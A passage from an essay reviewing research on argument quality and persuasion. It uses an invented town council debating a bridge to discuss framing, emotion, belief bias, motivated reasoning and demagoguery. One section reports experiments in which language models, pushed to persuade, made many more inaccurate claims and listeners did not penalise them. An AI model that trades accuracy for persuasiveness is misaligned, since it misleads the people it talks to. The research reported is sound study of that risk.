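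O'Keefe interprets the last row as support for his view, because a speaker who raises an objection and leaves it unanswered has failed to defend the claim. But some objections have no good answer. An engineer who admits that her gauge is sometimes wrong gives the council information it needs, yet judging by the figures, she would probably persuade slightly more people by not mentioning it. O'Keefe allows that ignoring objections altogether may be a worse fault than raising them without answering them.

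People with bad arguments can also use the practices in the table. The resident who attacks the engineer as an outsider can state his conclusion clearly, spell out his reasoning and name the neighbour who told him where she comes from. Most of the studies on naming sources used reputable ones, and the few that used poor sources had inconsistent results. O'Keefe's averages therefore show that honest speakers seldom lose much by being clear, but not that listeners can tell a good argument from a bad one.

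In *Normatively Responsible Advocacy* (2006), O'Keefe looked for cases where good conduct and success conflict. Patients think better of an operation when told it has a 90 per cent survival rate than when told it has a 10 per cent mortality rate, although the two figures describe the same results. A surgeon can influence a patient's decision by choosing which figure to give, and the patient will not notice. Giving both seems fairer, but O'Keefe points out that there is little evidence on whether the second figure cancels the effect of the first.

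He then generalizes from such cases. If two wordings of the same argument persuade people to different degrees, then under at least one of them people give the argument more or less weight than it deserves. On a strict reading, any choice of words that affects persuasion is suspect. That standard is too severe to enforce, because a speaker has to choose some wording, but it does show that the gap between quality and persuasiveness in these cases comes from the presentation, since the support is identical.

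O'Keefe's other examples concern what the audience already believes. Some studies suggest that people overestimate the dangers of smoking and that those who see more danger are less likely to smoke. A health campaigner who corrected the mistake might therefore lead more people to smoke. The campaigner could also say nothing false and rely on the audience's exaggerated fears. This would be hard to catch by checking the campaigner's claims, because the audience supplies the false premise.

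### Emotion, stories and hedging

The effect of emotion is hard to measure because emotional arguments tend to differ from calm ones in content too. Chen and Eger (2025), in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, tried to separate emotion from content by having the language model GPT-4o rewrite arguments to evoke more or less emotion while keeping their meaning. People who compared a sample of the originals with the rewritten versions rated their similarity in content at 4.5 out of 5.

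The experiment used 250 pairs of English and German arguments, many of them from parliamentary debates. Both arguments in a pair took the same side of the same issue, but one was more emotional. Five people said which argument in each pair was more convincing, first in the original wording and then with one or both arguments rewritten. In more than half of the comparisons, rewriting did not change the answer. Where it did, more emotional wording helped an argument more often than it hurt, especially in political debates.

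Chen and Eger could have missed smaller effects, because an argument may become more convincing without overtaking its rival. They also measured which argument people found convincing rather than whether they changed their opinions. But their results count against the idea that emotion usually overwhelms judgement.

Persuasiveness also depends on which emotion an argument appeals to. In an experiment with 395 students, arguments that appealed to positive emotions seemed stronger than neutral or negative ones. *Meta-Analysis of Anger and Persuasion* found that anger had no significant overall effect on what people intended to do (r = .06, p = .13). Anger did help when it was relevant to the issue, when the arguments were strong and when the message assured people that they could do something effective.

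The same meta-analysis found that argument strength played an important role only at lower levels of anger. If that holds generally, a very angry audience is about as easy to persuade as a calm one on average, but worse at telling strong arguments from weak ones. An experiment that measured only average persuasion would miss this difference.

Stories and hedging (words such as "probably" or "I think") relate differently to persuasion than to rated quality. *Investigating Subjective Factors of Argument Strength* (Quensel, Falk and Lapesa, 2025) compares two collections of arguments. The first contains about 5,300 short arguments, each judged by 15 to 17 people who said whether they would recommend it to a friend preparing a speech. The second comes from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post an opinion and give a point to any reply that changes their mind. The researchers used computer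 programs to detect stories, emotions and hedging.

Storytelling and hedging had contrasting effects in the two collections, so the features that raters approve of may not be the ones that change a particular person's mind. The effect of emotion depended on how the writer used it. But these are correlations in existing texts, and the collections differ in more than how they measured success. The organisers of the first had asked for impersonal arguments of at most 36 words, and the program found stories in fewer than 1% of them.

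Quensel and colleagues note that an earlier study of ChangeMyView, by Tan and colleagues, had linked hedging to more persuasion. Although hedging admits doubt, readers may take "probably" as a sign of honesty. Confidence is therefore not a reliable way to persuade people, at least on a forum whose members have asked to have their minds changed.

### Language models and the number of facts

Researchers can have a language model argue in a particular way thousands of times, which they could hardly do with human speakers. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the results with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

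The most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence. It moved agreement by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Two techniques from the psychology of persuasion did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive: moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on a sympathetic exchange of experiences. Adapting the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

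The number of checkable claims the model made mattered most. Across the different instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The researchers checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims using a model with web search, whose ratings correlated at .84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

About 81 per cent of the claims were accurate, but the most persuasive conversations were not the most accurate. When researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower. In the conditions that the researchers predicted would be most persuasive, 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 per cent.

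Persuasiveness and accuracy did not always move in opposite directions. When the researchers gave open models of different sizes the same further training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training models to imitate successful conversations made them more accurate but did not clearly change how persuasive they were. These systems all date from May 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for newer ones.

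Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether false claims made the models more persuasive. Telling one model to make up information did not make it more persuasive, but this is a weak test because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. As stronger evidence, they compared all the conditions, controlling for the total number of claims, and found no sign that more inaccurate claims were associated with more persuasion. Apparently, the models made more mistakes as they made more claims, and listeners did not penalise them.

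A maximally persuasive conversation contained 22.1 claims on average, of which about 15.5 were accurate and 6.6 inaccurate. An average conversation contained 5.6 claims, about 4.7 of them accurate and 0.9 inaccurate. The maximally persuasive conversation therefore contained about three times as many accurate claims and seven times as many inaccurate ones. The accurate and inaccurate counts are calculated from the published percentages.

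The fact-checkers judged whether each claim was true, not how well it supported the conclusion, so even a conversation with no falsehoods could be a poor argument. The researchers also told each model which side to take, and it would presumably have found plenty of facts for the other side if assigned it. If so, the number of supporting facts has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A listener should ask whether the other side could match those facts, but a long list makes this easy to forget.

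Later experiments tested what happens when the model has to say less. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 56 elite debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition. The debaters helped choose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They shifted people's agreement 8.3 points more than a conversation on a neutral topic did, and the models shifted it a further 4.6 points.

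The models' replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. In a second study, the researchers made a model write short replies at a human pace. Its advantage over debaters who had since practised against the models disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The restricted model was also 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted one. Because the restriction changed length, speed and the amount of information together, the experiment cannot separate their effects on listeners.

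The coached debaters made about 1.6 more checkable claims per conversation than before, but their improvement of 1.0 point was not statistically significant. This is consistent with the earlier result, because at 0.3 points per claim, 1.6 extra claims would add only about half a point, which the study could easily have missed.

The models' advantage over human speakers was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more, so knowledge gave listeners some protection. This only partly supports Socrates' argument that the orator's advantage depends on the audience's ignorance, because most of the advantage remained among the better informed. However, the listeners were ordinary members of the public, and even the better informed were hardly experts, as doctors would be when judging a speech about medicine.

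Questions with a known answer test more directly whether truth helps a speaker. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people and language models tried to change participants' answers, sometimes arguing for a true claim and sometimes for a false one. Models succeeded in 83 per cent of the conversations and humans in 65 per cent. True claims did better than false ones overall (p = .002) and when humans argued for them (p = .001). They also did better when models argued for them, but that difference fell just short of significance (p = .060). This is not enough to conclude that truth helps models less than it helps people.

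However, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites work by Danry and colleagues in which deliberately misleading explanations could persuade people more than accurate ones. A speaker who is free to invent evidence can make it fit the conclusion perfectly, while an honest speaker has to use the evidence that exists.

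## Biased decision-makers

Unlike the people who read about computer games, the councillors in the invented town start with their own opinions and interests. Some have believed for years that the bridge is sound, some own shops at its far end, and some belong to a party that promised to keep it open. Any of them could misjudge the engineer's report when they hear it.

### Belief bias, myside bias and motivated reasoning

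People show belief bias when they rate an argument higher because they already accept its conclusion. Psychologists have mostly studied it with syllogisms, which are short deductive arguments with two premises, such as "all bridges are structures, some structures are made of steel, so some bridges are made of steel". This conclusion is true but doesn't follow, because the steel structures might all be towers. Deans-Browne and Singmann explain in *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning* that people can tell valid syllogisms from invalid ones, though imperfectly. But they call more of them valid when they believe the conclusion. This is a mistake, because the truth of a conclusion has no bearing on whether it follows.

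Myside bias is producing, seeking or favouring arguments for one's own side. A councillor shows it if she lists six reasons to keep the bridge open and one to close it, or if she consults only engineers who are likely to agree with her. It is a lawyer's job to prepare this way, but a councillor is supposed to decide the question. Some researchers use the term more broadly. *On being drawn to different types of arguments* (2024) applies it to judging an argument's strength by one's own opinions, which Deans-Browne and Singmann call belief bias.

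The legal scholar Dan Kahan defines motivated reasoning as a tendency "to conform assessments of information to some goal or end extrinsic to accuracy" (quoted in Seremeta, Flecken and Andone, *Fallacies and biases*, 2024). The goal might be to protect an income or to remain a loyal member of a political group.

People's beliefs usually match what they want to be true, so the effects of belief and desire are hard to tell apart. They would differ for a shopkeeper on the council who fears that the bridge is unsafe but badly wants it to stay open. Belief bias would lead her to overrate the engineer's report that it is unsafe, while motivated reasoning would lead her to underrate it. Few experiments include people whose beliefs and desires conflict, so most cannot show which bias is at work.

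### How much agreement changes ratings

In three experiments published in *Cognition* in 2025, Deans-Browne and Singmann measured belief bias in everyday political arguments. They wrote good and bad arguments about ten disputed claims, such as that abortion should be legal in the United States. The good arguments gave statistics or a causal explanation. One compared the American rate of gun homicides with the average of 22 other rich countries (Hedrih, 2025, *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*). The bad arguments restated the claim or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. Before the first two experiments, 49 Americans, mostly Democrats, compared the good and bad versions side by side to check that the good ones seemed better.

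All participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. In the first experiment, they rated how true they thought eight of the claims were, on a scale from "extremely false" to "extremely true". They then rated the quality of an argument about each claim. They rated good arguments higher than bad ones, but whether they agreed with the conclusion affected their ratings roughly three times as much as whether the argument was good.

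Asking about beliefs first might have suggested to people that their beliefs were supposed to matter, so half the participants in the second experiment rated the arguments before stating their beliefs. The order made no detectable difference, and the results matched those of the first experiment, although these participants were less educated.

The third experiment had nearly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and tested two kinds of bad argument. One kind appealed to a well-known figure's opinion. The other was inconsistent, with some evidence supporting the conclusion and some opposing it. Participants again rated good arguments highest, but they preferred inconsistent arguments to appeals to authority. This surprised the researchers, who thought the inconsistent arguments made little sense when read carefully.

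The inconsistent arguments also allowed a closer test of bias. For each topic, the left-leaning and right-leaning versions used essentially the same sentences in a different order, followed by opposite conclusions. Participants on both sides gave higher ratings to the version that matched their own politics. Better evidence in one version therefore cannot by itself explain the difference in ratings.

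The figure of "three times" depends on what the researchers compared. They measured the effect of belief by comparing people who thought a claim extremely false with people who thought it extremely true, and the effect of quality by comparing good arguments with the particular bad ones they had written. Worse arguments could have produced a smaller ratio. *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, the preprint of the article, concludes more cautiously that beliefs play at least as large a role as quality.

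Two conference papers from the same laboratory show how much the ratio can vary. In both, Americans rated beliefs from 1 to 7 and arguments from 1 to 6. *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024) had 152 participants, and *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation* (Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues, 2025) had 112. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

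| Sample | Good arguments compared with | Effect of quality | Effect of belief, end to end | Belief divided by quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 152 people, 2024 | Appeals to authority | 1.45 points | 1.95 points | 1.3 |
| 152 people, 2024 | Inconsistent arguments | 0.79 points | 1.95 points | 2.5 |
| 112 people, 2025 | Inconsistent arguments | 0.68 points | 1.20 points | 1.8 |

People with mild opinions showed much less bias than people at the ends of the scale. In the 2024 sample, each step on the belief scale changed the rating of an argument by about 0.325 points. Two readers one step either side of neutral would therefore rate the same argument about 0.65 points apart. That is less than half the difference between the ratings of a good argument and an appeal to authority.

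Agreeing with a conclusion did not make people noticeably worse at discrimination, the ability to tell good arguments from bad. In both samples, readers rated good arguments above bad ones by about the same margin whether or not they accepted the conclusion. Deans-Browne and Singmann had earlier analysed similar ratings with signal detection, a method that separates discrimination from a general readiness to call arguments strong. In that analysis, people with stronger beliefs discriminated better, although a standard analysis of the same ratings found no such effect.

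If a biased councillor's beliefs make every argument for her own side seem stronger by a similar amount, she may still rank the arguments for closing the bridge in the right order. But the vote depends on comparing the best argument for closing it with the best argument for keeping it open, and she would get that comparison wrong.

Deans-Browne and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Keith Stanovich and Richard West, which had already found that people's beliefs predicted their ratings of arguments better than the arguments' strength did. Eight experts in philosophy had confirmed which arguments were strong. *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation* (Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues, 2026) found that 840 British adults rated identical arguments about immigrants differently depending on their attitudes to immigrants.

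### How beliefs affect the rating

A reader who agrees with an argument may remember other facts that support it and attribute them to the argument. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues tested this idea by having people rate arguments and then giving them a surprise memory test, in which they had to say which of a series of statements they had read. If agreement brings related knowledge to mind, people should be more likely to say they had read a statement they agree with, whether or not they had read it. The results did not fit this pattern for every argument, and the researchers suggest that people may use their beliefs to help their memory only when the test is difficult.

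Another possibility is that people first react to the conclusion and only judge the argument properly if they stop to think. *On being drawn to different types of arguments* tested this by recording the mouse movements of 249 British residents while they classified 48 short arguments as strong or weak. The arguments were about the death penalty, climate change and compensation for victims of online fraud. People made more mistakes when their opinion favoured the wrong answer. But on those arguments, correct answers took about as long as mistakes and involved no more hesitation, so people apparently did not need extra effort to avoid the bias.

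Participants in that experiment gave 23 per cent of their answers within a second, which is hardly enough time to read an argument. Excluding those answers changed none of the conclusions. But people who go through 48 arguments quickly for £2 may behave differently from jurors who have days to think.

Kahan has argued that effortful thinking makes motivated reasoning worse. For example, a clever councillor may look for faults in an engineer's report only because she dislikes its conclusion, and may find some that a less clever one would miss. *Reasoning about climate change* compared quick judgements with considered ones and found no evidence that favoured this account over its rivals. The results for climate-sceptical arguments fitted a simpler explanation, that thinking brings people's judgements into line with what they already believe. Thinking had no significant effect on judgements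 of arguments from the other side, perhaps because people had heard them before and already made up their minds about them.

These results give little reason to expect that more time to think will, by itself, make a council less biased, though it may still help councillors notice a gap in the evidence.

### When a prior belief should affect the rating

A person's prior can be a legitimate reason to doubt a source. If a stranger says that it is snowing in July, most people will reasonably doubt the stranger before they doubt their own belief that snow in July is unlikely. Probability theory can show how strong that doubt should be.

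Let H be the claim that the bridge is safe. One councillor gives H a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. A source then denies H. All the councillors know about the source is that it is equally likely to be reliable or a coin flip. A reliable source always tells the truth, while a coin-flip source affirms or denies H at random. The table shows what each councillor should now think, using 1,000 imagined cases.

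| | Councillor who gave H 0.9 | Councillor who gave H 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| H is true and a reliable source denies it | 0 | 0 |
| H is true and a coin-flip source denies it | 225 | 25 |
| H is false and a reliable source denies it | 50 | 450 |
| H is false and a coin-flip source denies it | 25 | 225 |
| All denials | 300 | 700 |
| Probability that the source is reliable | 50 / 300 = 0.17 | 450 / 700 = 0.64 |
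| Probability that H is true | 225 / 300 = 0.75 | 25 / 700 = 0.04 |

Both councillors began by giving the source an even chance of being reliable. After the same denial, one should think the source is probably worthless and the other should think it is probably reliable. If they then rated it out of ten, their ratings would differ greatly although neither had made a mistake. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues make a similar point about their own results, citing Hahn and Oaksford's Bayesian model to argue that it is not necessarily irrational for prior beliefs to affect ratings.

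The councillors still have to agree on how strong the denial is as evidence. Its probability is 0.25 if H is true and 0.75 if H is false, so each councillor should divide their odds on H by 3. The first councillor's odds fall from 9 to 3, and the second's from 1/9 to 1/27. Even if the first councillor doubts the source, she should lower her probability of H from 0.9 to 0.75 rather than ignore the denial.

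A biased councillor might use her belief twice. She could first use it to lower the source's chance of being reliable from 0.5 to 0.17, and then weigh the denial using 0.17 instead of 0.5. The denial would divide her odds by only 1.4, leaving her belief at about 0.87. Other people would find her mistake hard to see, because some distrust of a surprising source is reasonable.

This defence of differing ratings works best for reports of fact. It applies less clearly to a claim such as "abortion should be legal", because nobody can check how often a source has been right about such claims. The defence also justifies doubting the premises, but not doubting how well they would support the conclusion if true. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues told participants to rate how well the evidence supported the conclusion, so doubts about whether the evidence was true should have mattered less, though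 participants may not have separated the two judgements.

The same difficulty affects the test with rearranged sentences. A reader who accepts the sentences in favour of legal abortion and rejects those against it will think the passage supports legal abortion on balance, so her preference for that conclusion may come from her view of the premises. The test would be more convincing if participants had first agreed that every sentence was true.

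### Evidence that would show bias

Different ratings are therefore weak evidence of bias, so researchers need other measurements. They can, for example, ask people for their prior, how much they trust the source and how often such a source would make the same report if the claim were false, then calculate how much the report should change their belief. People are applying two standards if they consistently change their belief by as much as their answers imply when the news is welcome, but by less when it is unwelcome.

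Another test is to ask people to judge the method before anyone knows the result. A councillor who accepted the inspection method on Monday may reasonably trust it a little less on Tuesday, after it has condemned a bridge she thought was sound, but only by as much as the calculation allows. If she now objects to a procedure she knew about and approved on Monday, she is probably reacting to the result.

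To show motivated reasoning, researchers need to change what people want without changing what they believe. They could promise a random half of the participants a bonus if a claim turns out to be true. The promise isn't evidence for the claim, so if those participants rate the arguments for it more highly than the others do, their wishes have affected their judgement. Deans-Browne has said his team will next manipulate beliefs directly. That would show whether beliefs cause the difference in ratings, but the effect might still be the reasonable one in the table.

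### Whether evidence drives opponents apart

In a famous 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave 48 American students two invented studies of the death penalty, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other suggesting that it does not. Half the students supported the death penalty and half opposed it. Each group found the study that agreed with it more convincing and better conducted, even though the researchers had varied which method went with which result. They called this biased assimilation. By the end, supporters reported that they had become more favourable to the death penalty and opponents reported that they had become more hostile to it, a pattern known as polarisation.

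Charles Taber and Milton Lodge reported similar results in 2006, from experiments with students on gun control and affirmative action. Participants were told to judge the arguments fairly, but they still rated arguments for their own side as stronger and put more effort into finding objections to opposing arguments. The views of participants who had strong opinions or knew a lot about politics also tended to become more extreme. Seremeta and colleagues call accepting arguments that fit one's views confirmation bias, and rejecting those that don't disconfirmation bias.

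In both cases, the evidence for polarisation is weaker than the evidence for different ratings. Lord, Ross and Lepper asked the students how their opinions had changed, and people can be wrong about that. They also gave every student evidence for both sides. A control group that read nothing, or groups that each read evidence for only one side, would have shown how the evidence itself affected their opinions.

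In the survey experiments described in his book *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), the political scientist Alexander Coppock randomly assigned people to receive persuasive information or not and compared their opinions afterwards. Supporters and opponents of a policy usually moved towards the position the information supported, and by similar amounts. He and Andrew Guess also repeated the death penalty experiment with random assignment and found no sign that unwelcome evidence strengthened people's original views.

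Coppock's finding is compatible with biased ratings. In the source-reliability example, the councillors disagree about whether the source is reliable, yet both become less confident that the bridge is safe, one falling from 0.90 to 0.75 and the other from 0.10 to 0.04. People can therefore criticise an argument and still shift their beliefs towards its conclusion, and a researcher who records only the criticism will underestimate the shift.

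As with the claims about computer games, people may change their beliefs in the right direction but not by enough. Coppock's participants could all have given the evidence half the weight it deserved and still changed their views in parallel. His experiments also mostly used short messages in surveys, without a hostile crowd or a speaker trying to turn one group against another. Changes in opposite directions don't always show bias, either. Someone with good reason to think that a source usually lies should become more confident of H when the source denies it.

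In 2020, Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand instead questioned what researchers can infer when opposed groups judge the same information differently. In a typical experiment, Democrats and Republicans read a study that favours one party, and each group rates the study higher when it favours their own. Researchers often conclude that political loyalty has distorted people's reasoning. But the two groups also start with different beliefs about the facts and trust different sources. Randomly choosing which study people read does not remove these differences, because a study that pleases a Republican will usually also fit what she already believes.

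Motivated reasoning may still be common, but their criticism means that the usual experiment would give much the same result whether people were protecting their party or applying Bayes' rule to different priors. Deans-Browne and Singmann's results are ambiguous in the same way, although their conclusion is about beliefs and does not depend on people's motives.

The experiments support a more limited conclusion than the classic studies suggested. People rate arguments for their own side more highly, and which side an argument supports often affects their ratings more than its quality does. But good evidence against their side still usually persuades them a little, and researchers have seldom measured how much of the remaining resistance is unreasonable.

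### Legal argument and the preferred outcome

Judges should be open to persuasion, because a hearing is pointless if they have already decided. But *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* notes that a judge who always agrees with the most convincing advocate is also a bad judge. An experiment with law-trained participants suggests another danger, that arguments may help judges reach the outcome they already wanted.

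In *For the Sake of Argument*, Sheppard and Moshirnia (2013) asked 217 American law students and recent graduates to act as judges in an invented asylum case. A man who had fled political persecution stayed in the country after his visa expired and applied for asylum nearly 14 months later. Participants decided the case twice, in random order. In one phase they had no relevant law, so their decision showed which outcome they preferred. In the other phase, some had to follow a rule with a fixed deadline, which the man had missed, and others had to follow a standard that required him to apply within a "reasonable" time.

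About half of the participants also read ten short legal arguments, five for each side. One argument for asylum, for example, cited a case in which an appeal court had accepted a prisoner's brief eight months late, while one against it cited a case in which a court had dismissed a complaint that was eight months late. The researchers tried to make the two sets equally strong.

Participants could enter a draw for $300 if they convinced one of two colleagues that they had justified their verdict. They also learned that if they won, $75 would go to a pro-immigration charity or to a group critical of immigration policy, depending on their verdict. They therefore had reasons both to follow the law and to choose the outcome they liked.

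| What participants received | Number | Denied asylum without law | Denied asylum with law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline | 43 | 16% | 51% | +35 points |
| Fixed deadline and arguments | 46 | 13% | 22% | +9 points |
| "Reasonable time" | 59 | 22% | 32% | +10 points |
| "Reasonable time" and arguments | 69 | 9% | 20% | +11 points |

Most participants wanted to grant asylum. The fixed deadline alone led many of them to deny it, but it had much less effect when they also read the arguments. Under the vaguer standard, the arguments made almost no difference. Sheppard and Moshirnia conclude that participants used the arguments to justify the outcome they wanted. Someone who wants to grant asylum under a clear rule needs a legal justification, which the arguments supply. Under a vague standard, participants could already justify their preferred outcome without the arguments.

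The result depends on a small number of people. In the group that received only the deadline, about 15 more people denied asylum with the law than without it, compared with about 4 in the group that also read the arguments. Despite random assignment, the groups also differed before anyone had read an argument. Among those who first decided without the law, 6 per cent of the deadline-only group and 21 per cent of the arguments group denied asylum. This initial difference may explain part of the difference in how much the groups changed.

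There is also an innocent explanation for the arguments' effect. The deadline already favoured denial, so the arguments against asylum added little. From the arguments for asylum, an unbiased judge could have learned that courts sometimes excuse lateness and that the law set no penalty, and so become more willing to grant asylum. Sheppard and Moshirnia mention a related possibility, that seeing arguments in opposing pairs reminded participants how open to interpretation the law can be.

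Comparing participants who wanted opposite outcomes would help to decide between these explanations. If participants learned from the arguments that the deadline was less strict than it looked, opponents of asylum should also have become more willing to grant it. If participants used arguments only to justify what they wanted, opponents should have ignored the arguments for asylum. But only about half a dozen people in each deadline group had denied asylum without the law, too few for the comparison, and Sheppard and Moshirnia left them out of their analysis.

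Studies of the United States Supreme Court give some support to the less innocent explanation. Sheppard and Moshirnia cite a study by Andrea McAtee and Kevin McGuire in which experienced advocates were more likely to win only when a case attracted little press attention. In prominent cases, the justices' ideology predicted the result much better. Pamela Corley found that the Court's opinions borrowed more language from a brief when it was well written and when it suited the Court's ideology. These studies compare real cases that differed in many ways, so they cannot isolate the effect of argument. The experiment can, but it used students and a single invented case, with no judicial career at stake.

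Language models used as judges are also biased toward claims they agree with. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that models rated claims as more persuasive when the claims matched their training, even without a supporting argument. Telling the models to ignore whether they agreed did not reliably correct the scores.

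## Demagogic speakers and audiences

The resident who called the engineer an outsider gave the council no reason to think the bridge was safe, but the audience applauded him. Belief bias may explain some of the applause, because many residents already wanted the bridge to stay open. Others may have applauded because he stood up to an outsider on their behalf, whatever they thought of his argument. Critics have long called politicians who win support in this way demagogues. The word comes from ancient Greek, where it first meant a leader of the people and was not an insult.

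### What demagoguery is

Some writers define the demagogue as a type of leader. The American novelist James Fenimore Cooper described it in his essay "On Demagogues" (1838), from which Michael Signer took four tests in his book *Demagogue* (2009). Under these tests, demagogues present themselves as ordinary people opposed to the elite, have an emotional bond with their followers far beyond normal popularity, use that bond for their own ambitions, and break or threaten to break established rules and laws. Huey Long, who governed Louisiana around 1930, is a common example. He wore pyjamas to formal occasions and promised every family a home, a car, a radio and $2,000 a year.

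These tests help historians compare leaders but don't help the council judge a speech. The resident has no followers and may have no ambitions, so he fails most of the tests, though his attack on the engineer is the kind a demagogue might make. A leader who passes all four can still make a good argument.

In *Demagoguery and Democracy* (2017), the rhetoric scholar Patricia Roberts-Miller defines demagoguery as a way of arguing that reduces complicated policy questions to a conflict between a good in-group and a bad out-group. People stop asking what a policy would cost or whether it would work, and ask who supports it and how to punish the people to blame. Anyone can argue like this, including people with no power and people who sincerely believe what they say. She thinks demagogues rise to power where many people already argue this way, whereas the usual view is that demagogues cause people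 to argue this way.

In *How Propaganda Works* (2015), the philosopher Jason Stanley focuses mainly on the ideals that speakers appeal to. He describes a kind of demagogic speech that is presented as serving an ideal but helps to undermine it. The resident would have done this if he had demanded, in the name of open debate, that the council stop the engineer from speaking. Bor and Mazepus note in *Subverting democracy in the name of democracy* that politicians often justify attacks on democracy as attempts to save or improve it, but that little is known about how well these justifications work. Stanley's account covers a deception that Roberts-Miller's could miss, because the speaker need not mention an out-group. But it does not cover the resident's actual remark, which did not appeal to any ideal.

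*The Authentic Appeal of the Lying Demagogue* (Hahl, Kim and Zuckerman Sivan, 2018) defines demagoguery as an appeal to beliefs that many people hold privately but that public norms suppress. What counts as demagoguery under this definition depends heavily on the norms of the time. For example, a speech against slavery could count where most people felt obliged to defend slavery in public.

Roberts-Miller's account is the most useful for judging arguments, because the council can apply it without knowing a speaker's motives or popularity. It defines a demagogic argument as one that wins support by setting the audience against an out-group instead of giving reasons about the decision. The resident's attack fits this definition because it turned a question about steel and concrete into one about who belongs in the town.

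### What makes an audience demagogic

An audience is demagogic when it rewards a speaker for taking its side against an enemy, whatever support the speaker offers. One could test this by comparing how the audience reacts to speakers who take the same side but support it differently. Suppose one resident at a town meeting defends a bridge by pointing out that the engineer who criticized it never inspected the north pier, and another defends it by insulting the engineer. If the audience cheers the insult at least as loudly, the quality of the argument makes little difference. If it also boos an engineer who brings careful measurements, it is rewarding people for their side. The same residents might listen patiently to evidence about drains, where they have no enemy.

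Unlike people showing belief bias, members of a demagogic audience may know that an argument is poor and cheer it anyway, because they are judging the speaker's loyalty.

Such rewards can also change what speakers say. In a preregistered experiment with American social media users, some participants could earn more if the people who received their political messages rated them as truthful. The reward made these participants less truthful, because they sent false messages that suited the recipients' politics.

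### Fear, hatred and falsehood

Demagogic speeches are often emotional, populist or false, but none of these features makes an argument demagogic. An engineer who asks the council to imagine a school bus on a cracked bridge is appealing to fear. Douglas Walton argued in *The Place of Emotion in Argument* (1992) that such appeals can be legitimate but need caution, because speakers can use them to hide a lack of other support. The council can ask whether the danger is real, how probable it is, and whether closing the bridge would reduce it. Fear of a collapse is relevant because the council is deciding whether to prevent one, while fear of outsiders is irrelevant to that decision. An appeal to a relevant fear can still be excessive, for example if the chance of a collapse is one in ten million.

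A justified warning about a dangerous group is harder to classify. Suppose the police have good evidence that a gang of twelve is stealing bolts from bridges, and a speaker urges the council to post a guard. The speaker names an enemy and will probably make people hate the gang, but the thefts are a reason to post the guard. If the speaker then says that the thieves come from the next valley and asks the council to ban everyone who lives there, the argument becomes demagogic, because evidence against twelve people does not justify banning thousands of their neighbours.

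A speaker can also stir up hatred with true statements. Suppose that 100,000 immigrants live in a country and that one in a thousand commits a violent crime each year, the same rate as among everyone else. A speaker can choose the ten worst of these 100 crimes and describe them accurately. If immigrants committed half as many crimes, the speaker could still choose ten from the remaining 50. The list therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence that immigrants are unusually dangerous, although a fact-checker would find no errors in it. Stanley gives the example of an American politician who warns, "There are Muslims among us." The statement is true, but it suggests a danger for which the politician has given no evidence.

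Political scientists commonly define populism as the idea that society is divided between good ordinary people and a corrupt elite. A populist accusation can be true and relevant. If the mayor's brother owns the firm that would replace the bridge, residents have reason to ask whose interests the mayor is serving. Voters may also infer something about a politician's policies from populist language. PsyPost's *Populist appeals often signal ideology even when no policies are mentioned* describes experiments in which Neuner asked more than 1,400 Americans and 600 Britons to compare invented politicians. A voter who responds to populist language may therefore be responding partly to the policies it implies.

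False arguments need not be demagogic either, since the speaker may be mistaken, as when an engineer misreads a gauge. People who want to persuade others often expect the truth to help them. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025), in *Truth Is (Wrongly) Believed To Be More Persuasive*, had participants record true and false video messages about news events. The speakers wrongly expected their true messages to be more believable. When their task was to persuade, most told the truth even though they had an incentive to lie. Speakers who lie usually try to hide it. It is harder to explain why some politicians tell lies that almost anyone can check, and why their supporters don't seem to mind.

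### When supporters find a liar authentic

Hahl, Kim and Zuckerman Sivan distinguish two kinds of lie. A "special-access lie", such as Bill Clinton's denial of his affair with Monica Lewinsky, is about something the speaker is in a special position to know, and the liar hopes that nobody will find out. A "common-knowledge lie", such as Donald Trump's claim that his 2016 victory was the biggest in the electoral college since Ronald Reagan's, is about something the public can check. In the clearest cases, the audience knows that the statement is false and that the speaker knows it too.

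They propose that such a lie can make a politician seem authentic to people who think the political system is treating them unfairly. The lie signals loyalty because it openly breaks the establishment's rules. The politician gives up any chance of the establishment's approval, which makes a promise to fight it more credible.

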